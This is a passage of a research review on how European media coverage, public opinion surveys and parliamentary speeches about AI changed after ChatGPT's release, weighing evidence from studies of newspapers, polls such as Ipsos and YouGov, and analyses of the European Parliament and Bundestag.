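Headlines in the ten newspapers also became more negative after the launch. Sanguinetti and Palomo report that negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%, but positive headlines remained more common throughout. If the 59% is a change in the share of headlines that were negative, the number of negative headlines rose about eightfold, and the fivefold growth in coverage accounts for a little under three fifths of that increase.

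Sentiment scores are an imprecise measure of whether coverage turned towards risk. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of an *El País* headline about AI that detects breast cancer in the poorest women. The headline is good news about AI but also refers to illness and poverty, so software that scores words may rate it as positive or negative.

Partly for this reason, they built an index of what they call AI anxiety, the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control. The index combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether AI does things that only people do, whether the headline refers to the future, and how few real people and places it names. The index rose by 11% overall, but it fell by 7% in the national papers and rose by 61% in the regional ones.

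Among the European national newspapers, anxiety in AI coverage fell by 20% in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, by 9% in *Le Monde* and by 6% in *The Guardian*, and rose by 13% in *El País*. Coverage generally became more anxious in papers that had suddenly taken up the subject. Sanguinetti and Palomo think experience of covering AI explains the difference, since a newsroom that has followed a technology for years is less likely to write about it as if it were new.

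The explanation is plausible, but *La Voz de Galicia* does not fit it. The paper had covered AI steadily, and its score still rose by 59%, though from the lowest starting level of the ten. Some regional papers contributed few headlines, so their percentages can vary widely. The index is also a poor measure of attention to risk, because only one of its nine features directly concerns dangers. A headline that has a chatbot as its subject and names no person can score high even if it reports good news.

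British coverage also seems to have been mixed. Roe and Perkins (2023, discussed by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Sanguinetti and Palomo) read 671 UK media headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. They found the coverage sensational but too varied to sort into positive and negative. Their sample starts after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show whether coverage changed. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found mostly favourable coverage in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, but its sample ends 13 days before the launch, so it cannot show a change either.

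### Who did the talking

Scientists should be prominent in the coverage if their warnings turned it towards danger. Meißner found that industry voices clearly dominated German reporting on text generators up to April 2023. But Lüders, Promies and colleagues found that scientists and businesspeople were nearly balanced in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024 (*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*).

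The two results may both be right. Meißner studied online news in the first months, when the story was largely about a company and its product. Lüders and colleagues studied print outlets over a period almost three times as long, which included the warnings, the summer of 2023 and the negotiations over the AI Act. Scientists could have become more prominent in the coverage over time, though the difference between online and print outlets might explain the differing results just as well.

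Lüders and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of expertise among these people, building AI systems and studying how the systems work and what their limits are. Expertise in building was more common, and the researchers see a shortage of independent assessment. Ryazanov and colleagues found that frames about leaders, mostly company heads and politicians, had also become more frequent in the English-language sample.

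Experts may still have made the news more worried, because company heads were issuing warnings too. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement, and a newspaper that quoted him on it would have been quoting a businessman. But it is harder to credit the change to independent scientists, because many of the people journalists asked about the dangers were selling AI.

### The product or the warnings?

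The growth in coverage is easier to explain than the turn towards danger. In the German count, coverage was flat for a long period, and most of the growth came after that but before the warnings, as one would expect if ChatGPT caused the growth.

The timing of the turn towards risk is less certain. Ryazanov and colleagues compare two six-month periods, so the extra language about danger could have appeared in December, with the first stories about cheating, or in April, with the reaction to the pause letter. Warnings trebled, but the count gives a police warning about scam emails the same weight as a warning from Hinton, so the increase can't be attributed to experts alone.

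The anxiety index for the ten newspapers began to fall in March 2023, in both the national and the regional group. If the experts' warnings had made headlines more fearful, the index should have risen in the following weeks. But the index mostly measures style, so its fall is only weak evidence against the experts' influence on coverage.

The other finding, from the United States, is slight evidence against ChatGPT having turned coverage towards risk. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Their tone became a little more negative over the seven years, while talk about the future became more hopeful. Paluch also compared the months just before and after three OpenAI releases. Tone became significantly more negative only after the release of GPT-3, an earlier and much less famous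 model. ChatGPT's launch made no reliable difference overall.

If that also held in Europe, the first month of ChatGPT coverage would have been no gloomier than earlier coverage, and would have turned towards danger only later. But Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and so missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT or "AI", which probably became much more common after the launch. One month is also a short time for reports of fraud and cheating to build up.

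The kinds of danger reported are better evidence than the dates. Reporters would find fraud, cheating and fake content if they tried the product or talked to people who had. The best-known experts added warnings about loss of control and extinction, but there is no sign that these gained a larger share of English-language coverage up to the end of May 2023. Only the growth in mentions of unspecified threats fits the campaigns at least as well as it fits use of the product, since a letter signed by famous people can leave readers and journalists feeling that something is dangerous without a clear idea of what.

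News coverage therefore both grew and turned towards risk, at least on popular English-language sites, and ChatGPT is the more likely cause of most of both changes. In continental Europe, the growth is well documented in Germany and in a handful of Spanish and French newspapers. The turn towards risk is less well documented there, because the evidence is about tone and headlines, and because German coverage still gave more attention to opportunities than to risks.

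## Whether the public became more aware and more worried

Many Europeans heard of ChatGPT within months of its release, and by the middle of 2023 more of them said that AI made them nervous. But awareness and worry do not always rise together. In the Netherlands, awareness of ChatGPT rose by 32 percentage points during 2023, while the average opinion of its effect on society was almost the same at the end of the year as at the start.

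Very few pollsters asked Europeans the same question before and after ChatGPT's launch. Our World in Data, a British research site, says long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare even for the United States. The best European exceptions come from the polling companies Ipsos, which asked people in ten European countries about AI in late 2021 and again in mid-2023, and YouGov, which has asked Britons about the causes of human extinction since 2016.

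### Hearing of ChatGPT

The fullest record of how awareness spread comes from the Netherlands. For *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, Roeland Dubèl and four colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked a panel of Dutch adults the same questions four times between January and October 2023. Those who had heard of ChatGPT also rated how large its effect on society would be, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (large), and whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7).

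| 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (1 to 7) | Worse or better (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January/February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March/April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July/August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September/October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

More than half of the Dutch online panel had heard of ChatGPT within about two months of its release, before any of the well-known expert warnings. The later figures are probably a little too high for the Dutch population, because asking people about ChatGPT tells them it exists and members of an online panel may be more open to technology than others. The researchers also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they had not, in case they had changed their answer to skip questions, so awareness in the panel could hardly fall.

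News coverage partly explains how awareness of ChatGPT spread. Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023. They estimated how many of these each panel member was likely to have seen, using the person's reading habits and the number of articles each outlet had published in the four weeks before a survey. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, their model predicts that 54% of those with fairly high exposure would have heard of it by the next survey, against 45% of those with fairly low exposure. The difference is substantial, but many people who saw little news evidently heard about ChatGPT some other way, perhaps from friends, colleagues or their children.

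The Netherlands may not be typical. At the end of 2025, around 80% of people in nine European countries were familiar with ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*, a summary by CEDMO, a Central European network that studies digital media. In the Czech Republic the figure was 72%. The Dutch panel had passed both figures more than two years earlier. In the UK, 97% of adults in a 2025/26 government survey said they were at least aware of AI, according to DSIT, the British technology ministry. That share cannot rise much further, so the question is no longer of much use for tracking attention.

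In the ten European countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2021 and 2023, the average share of people who said they had a good understanding of what AI is rose from 58% to 64%. The share who said they knew which products and services use AI rose only from 40% to 41%.

### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

The longest series on unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction. The series covers the United States and appears in the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group's European results are scattered across other organisations' publications. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind Elsey and Moss's British survey, cites an early Dutch figure, and PauseAI's list of polls gives later Dutch and British figures without dates.

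| Country | When | Named AI | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Probably around the end of 2022 | 11% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Netherlands | Probably 2024 | 19% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| United Kingdom | Probably 2024 | 19% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Great Britain | July–August 2024 | 9% | Elsey and Moss |
| United States | December 2022 | 7% | Existential Risk Observatory |
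| United States | April 2023 | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| United States | April 2024 | 15% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| United States | December 2025 | 24% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| United States | Later in 2026 | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |

The approximate dates are based on the American figures given beside the European ones. The first Dutch result appears next to an American figure of 7%, and the later pair next to an American rise from 7% to 15%.

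If the Dutch samples had about 300 people each, like the American ones, the rise from 11% to 19% is larger than chance would usually produce. It is the only sign in Europe of growing unprompted awareness, and it comes from two small surveys by a group that campaigns on the subject. Britain has only two results, 19% from the Observatory and 9% from Elsey and Moss, and they don't establish a trend. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them, which most likely reflects differences in who took part, the wording, or what the researchers counted as AI.

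Although the American series does not measure European opinion, it is a useful check on the claim that the expert warnings of spring 2023 made many more people think of AI as a threat to humanity. If they had, awareness should have jumped soon afterwards. It rose by only three points in the year from April 2023, the slowest growth in the series and well within the margin of error. Most of the increase came after April 2024, and the Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026 may explain the latest part of it.

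The levels in the series may also be too high. In August 2025, YouGov let people in nine countries, including the United States, choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and no more than 16% in any country chose robots or AI. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's American participants named AI without being given a list. People normally find it easier to pick an answer than to produce one, so the Observatory's participants, recruited through the paid survey website Prolific, were probably more concerned about AI than other Americans.

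### The British tracker

YouGov's British results are better evidence of change because they include two surveys from before ChatGPT. In 2016, 5% of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The figure was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in YouGov (2023), an article published about a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. No other cause on the list was chosen by a larger share of people than in 2022.

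This is the strongest polling evidence that the warnings affected public opinion in a European country, because the poll was taken at about the time the statement was in the headlines. But the previous wave was 15 months earlier, so the rise could have begun with ChatGPT, the pause letter or Hinton's interviews. The rise may also have been a brief reaction to the news.

Some evidence suggests that the public did become more aware and more worried. According to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% of people in each of the nine countries chose AI in August 2025. Six of the countries are European: Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. So the British figure was no higher than in 2023, after two more years of warnings and much better AI. Nuclear war was the most common choice in every country, at 53% to 65%.

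However, other news affects which extinction risks people choose from a list. YouGov found that 43% of Britons chose nuclear war in January 2022, and that this rose by 18 points after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the other causes stayed about the same. Respondents can pick only three causes, so a war or a pandemic could lead fewer people to choose AI even if nobody had become less worried about it.

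YouGov also asked Britons which threats the government should have realistic contingency plans for, letting them choose as many as they liked. Support for planning against robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in early 2022 and 64% in 2023. The first increase is good evidence that people were already becoming more attentive before ChatGPT. In January 2022, ten months before its release, YouGov described that increase as the biggest change for any threat since 2016. But support took nearly six years to rise those 17 points, and then rose another 20 in little more than a year.

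Even in 2023, when Britons were asked what first came to mind about AI, 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and only 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential. The share who thought humanity was likely to die out in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. Some people apparently ranked AI higher than before among the ways the world might end, but did not think the world was more likely to end.

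### Nervousness before and after the launch

Two waves of an Ipsos survey come closest to a before-and-after test of worry across several European countries. Ipsos surveyed people from 19 November to 3 December 2021 for *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and from 26 May to 9 June 2023 for *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023). Both times, respondents said whether they agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous", and whether these had more benefits than drawbacks.

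| Country | Nervous, 2021 | Nervous, 2023 | More benefits, 2021 | More benefits, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 42% | 50% | 38% | 39% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 31% | 37% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 37% | 42% |
| Great Britain | 50% | 65% | 38% | 46% |
| Hungary | 31% | 46% | 49% | 48% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| Poland | 30% | 38% | 48% | 47% |
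| Spain | 48% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Sweden | 37% | 53% | 40% | 39% |
| Average | 37% | 50% | 42% | 45% |

Nervousness rose in all ten countries, by 13 points on average. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) treats the 2021 samples as accurate to within 3.5 points in the five largest countries, where each had about 1,000 people, and 5 points in the others, where each had about 500. Spain's three-point rise could therefore be due to chance, and the eight-point rises in Belgium and Poland are only slightly larger than chance might produce. Italy, where the Garante blocked ChatGPT, had the largest rise, but France had one nearly as large without a block, so the block may not explain Italy's.

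Over the same 18 months, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose slightly. In Britain and the Netherlands, both nervousness and belief in AI's benefits rose clearly. One might expect this if people had tried a product, or watched others try it, and found it both useful and unsettling. Warnings alone should have made people more nervous without making them see more benefits.

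The timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings made people more nervous, because both came after the first survey wave and before the end of the second, during which the extinction statement appeared. In the 24 countries that Ipsos surveyed both times, nervousness rose by an average of 12 points, according to Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI*. The rise in Europe was about the same, so the main cause was probably something that reached the whole world rather than the EU's debate about its AI law.

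### Eurobarometer's changing questions

Eurobarometer goes back further than Ipsos and covers the whole EU, but its question has changed over the years. In 2012, 70% of respondents had a positive view of robots, and in 2014, 64% did. In 2017, when the question covered robots and artificial intelligence together, 61% were positive. In spring 2024, 62% were positive about robots and AI in the workplace.

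Opinion appears to have become less favourable before ChatGPT's release but not after it, though this may partly reflect differences between the survey questions. The 2012 question about robots probably made many people think of factory machinery, while the 2024 question could have made them think of a chatbot that drafts emails. The 2024 wording also excluded most of what worried people in 2023, such as deepfakes, fraud and cheating at school. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the varied and shifting meaning of "AI" among the basic difficulties of studying public opinion on the subject.

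The question of whether AI needs careful management has the opposite problem, because agreement was so high before ChatGPT that it could hardly have risen. In 2017, 88% of Eurobarometer's respondents said that robots and AI required careful management. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, also reported overwhelming agreement among Europeans and Americans that AI needs careful management. In 2024, Eurobarometer asked whether AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, and 84% agreed. Such agreement is also weak evidence of worry, since people might say the same of many familiar things.

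Fear of job losses is the clearest evidence that Europeans were worried about AI before ChatGPT. In 2017, 74% of EU citizens expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created. In early 2026, Statistics Netherlands found that about three quarters of Dutch adults expected AI to cause job losses (Yeni Şafak, *Three-quarters of Dutch adults fear AI will cause job losses, survey finds*, 2026). The surveys covered different populations and used slightly different questions, so they do not prove that opinion stayed the same. ChatGPT made the fear more immediate, and probably spread it to office workers and writers who had once thought of robots as a problem for factories.

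### What the Dutch panel thought of ChatGPT

Dubèl and colleagues looked for a moral panic, a burst of intense and exaggerated public alarm, and did not find one. Dutch coverage of ChatGPT rose at first and then gradually fell. Its overall tone stayed about the same, with fewer negative sentences and more neutral ones over time. The researchers report a slight trend towards more positive views among the public.

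The positive trend is measured from a low point. The average rating fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, then recovered to 3.59. The researchers' model compares each answer with the same person's previous answer, so the trend it estimates starts with the March and April ratings. Over the whole period, opinion ended about where it began, slightly on the negative side of the scale's midpoint of 4.

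GPT-4, the data leak, the pause letter and the Italian block all came in March, so the low point could be a brief effect of the bad news. It could also reflect a change in who rated ChatGPT. Only people who had heard of it gave a rating, and many more had heard of it by the second survey. If those who heard later were more sceptical, the average would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found this pattern on Twitter.

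Panel members whose usual newspapers and websites wrote more negatively about ChatGPT were not significantly more negative about it themselves. Cohen's remark about the press fits this quite well, since Dutch outlets seem to have got some of their readers to think about ChatGPT without visibly influencing their opinion of it.

A weak measure could produce the same result. The researchers knew which outlets people usually read, but not which articles. They scored tone by machine-translating each sentence about ChatGPT into English and having a language model label it negative, neutral or positive. The labels agreed reasonably well with those of a human coder on 100 sentences, but several steps of estimation can easily hide a small effect. An effect on views may also take longer than four weeks to appear, or come from television and social media, whose tone they did not measure.

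The panel has no survey from before ChatGPT's release. This is a minor problem for measuring awareness, which must have started near zero, but a bigger one for measuring worry, because the launch may have changed Dutch attitudes to AI before the panel's first questions in January 2023. Ipsos found that 14% more of the Dutch population were nervous about AI in mid-2023 than in late 2021, which suggests that the launch could have had this effect. The panel's steady ratings cover one product over nine months, so they are compatible with a large earlier change in how people felt about AI.

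### How worried were Germans in spring 2023?

Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In April 2023 the Centre for AI Risks & Impacts (KIRA) surveyed 2,500 German adults. *Little Trust in the State when it Comes to AI Regulation*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt, reports the results. The table shows them alongside the Allensbach poll from the same month and Ipsos' German figure from a few weeks later.

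| What Germans said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely against developing new AI technologies | 17.6% | KIRA |
| AI will have a very negative effect on the world within ten years | 22.1% | KIRA |
| Somewhat or definitely against developing new AI technologies | 37.5% | KIRA |
| Mainly worried about AI | 40% | Allensbach |
| AI products and services make me nervous | 46% | Ipsos |
| A superintelligent AI that threatens humanity is among the most worrying possible effects | 58.4% | KIRA |

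In surveys, fewer than a fifth of Germans opposed AI, but most feared a superintelligence. These findings are compatible because the surveys differed in how strong a feeling people had to express and in whether the question itself described a danger.

The last figure is the most surprising, because more people chose a superintelligent AI than AI's influence on public debate (56.7%) or widespread surveillance (54.0%), even though German news coverage at the time was mostly about the economy and fake content. The pause letter had appeared only weeks before. People could evidently choose several effects, and a threat to humanity is the gravest one a survey could list. Those who chose it may have meant that it would be the worst outcome, not that they expected it.

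YouGov's later poll supports this reading. In August 2025, no more than 16% of Germans put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The polls were two years apart, but the bigger difference is that KIRA's respondents compared AI's possible effects with one another, while YouGov's compared AI with nuclear war, climate change and disease. Someone can consider AI one of the most frightening things about computers and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone.

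Neither KIRA nor Allensbach had asked these questions before ChatGPT, so their polls don't show whether Germans had become more worried. The only before-and-after comparison for Germany comes from Ipsos, which found a rise of nine points, one of the smaller rises in Europe.

### Britain and the continent in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 most Europeans had tried AI, and clear differences in opinion had appeared between countries. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 38% to 39% of Britons and Americans had an unfavourable view of AI and about 25% had a favourable one. Spaniards were the most positive of the nine nationalities, with 37% favourable and 21% unfavourable. In Britain, the share of people who thought AI had damaged job security was 56 percentage points higher than the share who thought it had helped. In Italy and Spain, slightly more people thought it had helped than thought it had done damage.

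A larger survey found a similar divide a year later. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes interviews by the pollster Mandate with nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven countries of continental Europe. Half of the Americans and 46% of the Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of the continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or did not know what to think. In every country, women were more negative than men.

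Tibor Dessewffy suggests that continental Europeans are calmer because AI has not yet caused a wave of job losses there, and because huge data centres have not provoked the same local opposition as in America. These may be part of the reason, but Britons were more nervous even before ChatGPT. In Ipsos' 2021 survey, 50% of Britons were nervous about AI, compared with an average of 35% in the other nine European countries. By 2023 the gap had widened only slightly, to 17 points, so ChatGPT seems to have raised nervousness by similar amounts in Britain and on the continent.

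Britain is therefore a poor guide to the rest of Europe. In April 2026, researchers at King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and found that 48% would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41% were afraid of it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity (King's College London, *AI and the future of work*, 2026). Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026). The 41% who were afraid in 2026 and the 65% who were nervous in 2023 do not show that Britons calmed down, since fear is a stronger word than nervousness.

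Attitudes also differ between European countries. In CEDMO's survey at the end of 2025, 62% of Estonians called AI exciting, while 62% of the French called it ominous and 60% worried about its future use. Yet in Mandate's survey, 44% of the French were neutral or undecided about AI. These results can both be right, because people may worry about what AI will become without having decided whether it is good or bad overall.

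None of these later surveys repeats a question Ipsos asked in 2021, so they cannot show whether Europeans as a whole were more worried in 2026 than in 2023. They do show that most people on the continent did not turn against AI as they became familiar with it. In CEDMO's nine countries, 63% of people had tried ChatGPT, and 83% of its users found it useful.

### Why people can know of a danger and rank it low

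Dessewffy calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning that people feel strongly about it but do not rank it among their top concerns. In the United States, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% did both. Most of those who ranked AI highly therefore did not think it likely to cause extinction, and were presumably concerned about effects closer to their own lives.

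European surveys do not combine the two questions in this way, but they suggest several reasons for the same gap. The simplest is that a ranking has few places, and other problems already fill them. Since October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, people in Great Britain have most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS 2026). People who cannot pay their rent may believe that AI is dangerous but worry more about the rent.

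People also tend to expect AI's harms to fall on others. In the nine countries YouGov surveyed, the most common view by far was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and 66% of Britons held it. Yet between 67% and 80% of workers were not worried about their own current job. Even among adults under 30 in the five continental countries, no more than 38% worried about AI's effect on their future careers.

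Extinction is even harder for people to connect with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the scenario that relates to them personally. The British figures are consistent with this. According to PauseAI's list, about half of Britons told the pollster Public First that they were very or somewhat worried about AI causing human extinction, and their average estimate of the chance was 9%. Yet only 9% of Elsey and Moss's respondents thought of AI unprompted.

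People can support strict rules on AI even when the issue is not a priority for them. PauseAI's list also includes a YouGov poll in which 60% of Britons favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. A politician who backed such a ban might please most voters but gain few votes, because few people choose a party for its policy on AI.

Some worry about AI may also reach politicians as worry about jobs. The share of British adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026, about the highest since the statistics office began asking in October 2022. A weak labour market could explain the whole rise. But if some of these people had AI in mind, a poll that counts only those who name AI as an important issue will miss them.

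## Whether parliaments and governments changed what they said

European politicians spoke about AI much more often after ChatGPT's release, but those in the European Parliament kept describing it in much the same way. The clearest changes came from Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak, who in 2023 began to warn of extinction or of losing control of AI.

### More speeches, the same story

The two main studies of the European Parliament seem to disagree. Suter and colleagues collected speeches made from 2014 to 2024 in the European Parliament, the Swiss Federal Assembly, the US Congress and the Parliament of Singapore. They used automated text analysis and close reading to identify issue frames, the subjects under which politicians discuss AI. Talk of AI surged in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. US legislators stressed defence,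 Singaporean legislators stressed innovation and the workforce, and MEPs stressed ethical governance. Swiss legislators said relatively little about AI and concentrated on regulation.

Goldmann and Plümer studied narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. CAIS reports that the launch of ChatGPT had little impact on these narratives. People and institutions appeared in them mostly as heroes or beneficiaries. The narratives expressed confidence that politicians could govern AI, and covered subjects from security and surveillance to global competition.

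Goldmann's *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* compares the European Parliament with the German Bundestag. Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the Bundestag. A narrative here is a structured account of a problem, including who is responsible and why a course of action is justified. According to the preliminary findings, both parliaments relied mostly on "stories of control", in which AI poses real challenges but the right policies can manage them.

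Separating the number of speeches from their content removes much of the conflict between the two studies. Suppose that MEPs gave 20 speeches about AI in one year and 200 a few years later, and that 60% dealt with ethics and regulation in both years. Counting the speeches would show a surge led by ethics and regulation, from 12 speeches to 120, but someone who looked at what the speeches argued might see no change.

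An earlier conference paper by Suter and colleagues reports that attention rose particularly on ethics and regulation, so these subjects probably took up a larger share of the speeches than before. If so, the studies would still disagree to some extent. But a speech that calls for ethical rules usually assumes that rules can keep AI under control, which is the story Goldmann and Plümer found, so more speeches of this kind would reinforce that story.

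The choice of texts may also matter, because an MEP can say almost anything in a debate, whereas a report or resolution needs a majority. Mady Delvaux's 2016 warning about the survival of the human species did not get through committee. If a few MEPs began to talk about extinction in 2023, this would appear in speeches long before it appeared in Parliament's official documents, and a handful of speeches would hardly affect the main findings of either study. The evidence therefore shows that Parliament's dominant story stayed the same, but it does not rule out a change in some members' views.

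### How much was due to the AI Act?

The AI Act's timetable probably accounts for some of the rise in the European Parliament, because a few long debates can change the count a great deal. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) uses 133 European Parliament debates between 2000 and 2023 that mentioned AI, with 5,019 speeches. That is fewer than six debates a year, with an average of 38 speeches each, so three extra debates on one law could add more than a hundred speeches.

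The AI Act does not explain why the Swiss, American and Singaporean legislatures also talked more about AI, since none of them was voting on it. The most likely cause is something that reached all four legislatures at about the same time. The release of ChatGPT fits that description well, but the expert warnings of 2023 were also international news.

Worldwide counts point to the same period. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute HAI, tracks how often AI comes up in national legislatures. Three editions give these totals:

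| Edition | Mentions in the first year | Mentions in the following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,547 (2021) | 1,340 (2022) | −13% |
| 2024 | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | +74% |
| 2025 | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | +21% |

The figures come from *Global AI Index 2023 AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, and from two Stanford HAI publications, *Policy and Governance* and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Only the two numbers in the same row can be compared. The 2025 report calls its change of method slight, but its total for 2023 is 28% lower than the 2023 total published a year earlier.

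The fall in 2022 is evidence against a steady rise in parliaments' interest before ChatGPT, but the totals include many countries outside Europe. They are also a poor measure of how much politicians talked about AI, because the 2025 edition counts a session once whether AI came up in a single remark or was discussed all day.

### National parliaments

Some European parliaments had been talking about AI for years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the British Parliament were still rising in 2020. In 2022, Spain had 273 mentions, the most of any country in the index, and the UK had 146.

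Spain still led in 2024, with 314 mentions. The UK was not among the top three, so it had at most 123, the total for third-placed Australia. Neither figure suggests a large and lasting jump, but the change of method makes comparisons between 2022 and 2024 unreliable. The British Parliament also did not sit for several weeks in 2024 because of a general election, and mentions could have peaked in 2023 and then fallen.

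In Germany, parliamentary activity on AI seems to have peaked before ChatGPT. CAIS's *How AI is Negotiated in the Bundestag* (2025) describes Goldmann's preliminary analysis of plenary debates from 2017 to 2025. Goldmann found significantly more AI-related activity in the 2017 to 2021 term than in the following one, even though ChatGPT appeared about a year into the later term. By contrast, German news coverage of AI over the same period was flat until the end of 2022 and then rose several times over.

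The release of ChatGPT did not make AI a bigger subject in the Bundestag than it had been before, though this does not mean that German politicians were indifferent to it. CAIS suggests that AI policy may have moved from Berlin to Brussels, which is plausible because the Bundestag could not write its own version of the AI Act. The earlier parliamentary term was also unusually busy for AI, because the government adopted a national AI strategy in 2018 and the Bundestag ran a commission of inquiry on AI until 2020. The later term was a few months shorter because of an early election.

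German politicians also tended to treat AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (2024) collected 6,421 statements by parties, interest groups, scientists and officials from parliamentary debates, government consultations and quality newspapers, and most participants defined AI this way. Goldmann found that, after stories of control, the Bundestag's documents most often contained stories of decline, while the European Parliament's contained stories of improvement. MEPs may have been more optimistic because they were writing a law they hoped would become a model for the world.

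The Swiss parliament's response was modest. The legal website datenrecht.ch lists several proposals and questions from 2023. One member wanted the government to clarify the legal situation of AI and promote innovation, another asked whether Switzerland had the studies it needed to combat disinformation, and a parliamentary initiative dealt with decisions that are partly automated. These proposals and questions concerned present harms and legal uncertainties like those the Commission's experts had discussed in 2018.

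### Did AI become a contested issue?

Poseliuzhna asked whether AI was becoming politicised in the EU, which she defined as the issue becoming more salient, more kinds of people and organisations joining the debate, and opinion becoming polarised. She relied on policy documents, press reports and other researchers' findings. Her article was accepted in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit.

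She found that AI had become a more prominent issue and that more people and organisations were taking part. More than 150 representatives of large European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, signed a letter that called the proposed AI Act too restrictive. On the other side, 118 organisations signed a paper against letting AI developers decide too freely whether their own systems were high-risk.

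Poseliuzhna found disagreement between campaigners and companies but no clear polarisation of society. National parliaments had taken up AI late and argued little about it, partly because migration and the effects of the pandemic seemed more urgent. More radical positions were only beginning to appear, and a French far-right leader was trying to make use of the debate. She compared AI with the energy transition, where most people agree on the goal but disagree over nuclear power and emission fees, and thought that AI could become similarly divisive once it affected daily life.

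Her conclusion is a little stronger than her evidence. She writes that AI in the EU "is becoming politicized", but also that clear politicisation would require polarisation, which she did not find. By autumn 2023, AI seems to have become prominent without becoming a party-political issue.

The European elections of June 2024 support that reading. CAIS's *New Issue, Old Topics* (2025) summarises a study by Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach, based on interviews with MEPs and manifestos from the main European parties and national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. AI was not a prominent campaign issue. Left-wing parties wrote more about regulation and social effects, and right-wing parties more about economic opportunities, but they broadly agreed that AI should be ethical, transparent and "human-centric". AI may have received little attention partly because the EU had just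 approved the AI Act. Poseliuzhna had wondered whether the law would calm the debate if people thought it had resolved the main questions.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a larger and more recent study, shows clearer party differences. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, 20 of them European, between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a Google language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

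Parties raised AI and work about equally often but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten from the radical left presented it as a threat. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right presented it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third, since a speech could do both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, while Greens mentioned threats somewhat more often than opportunities.

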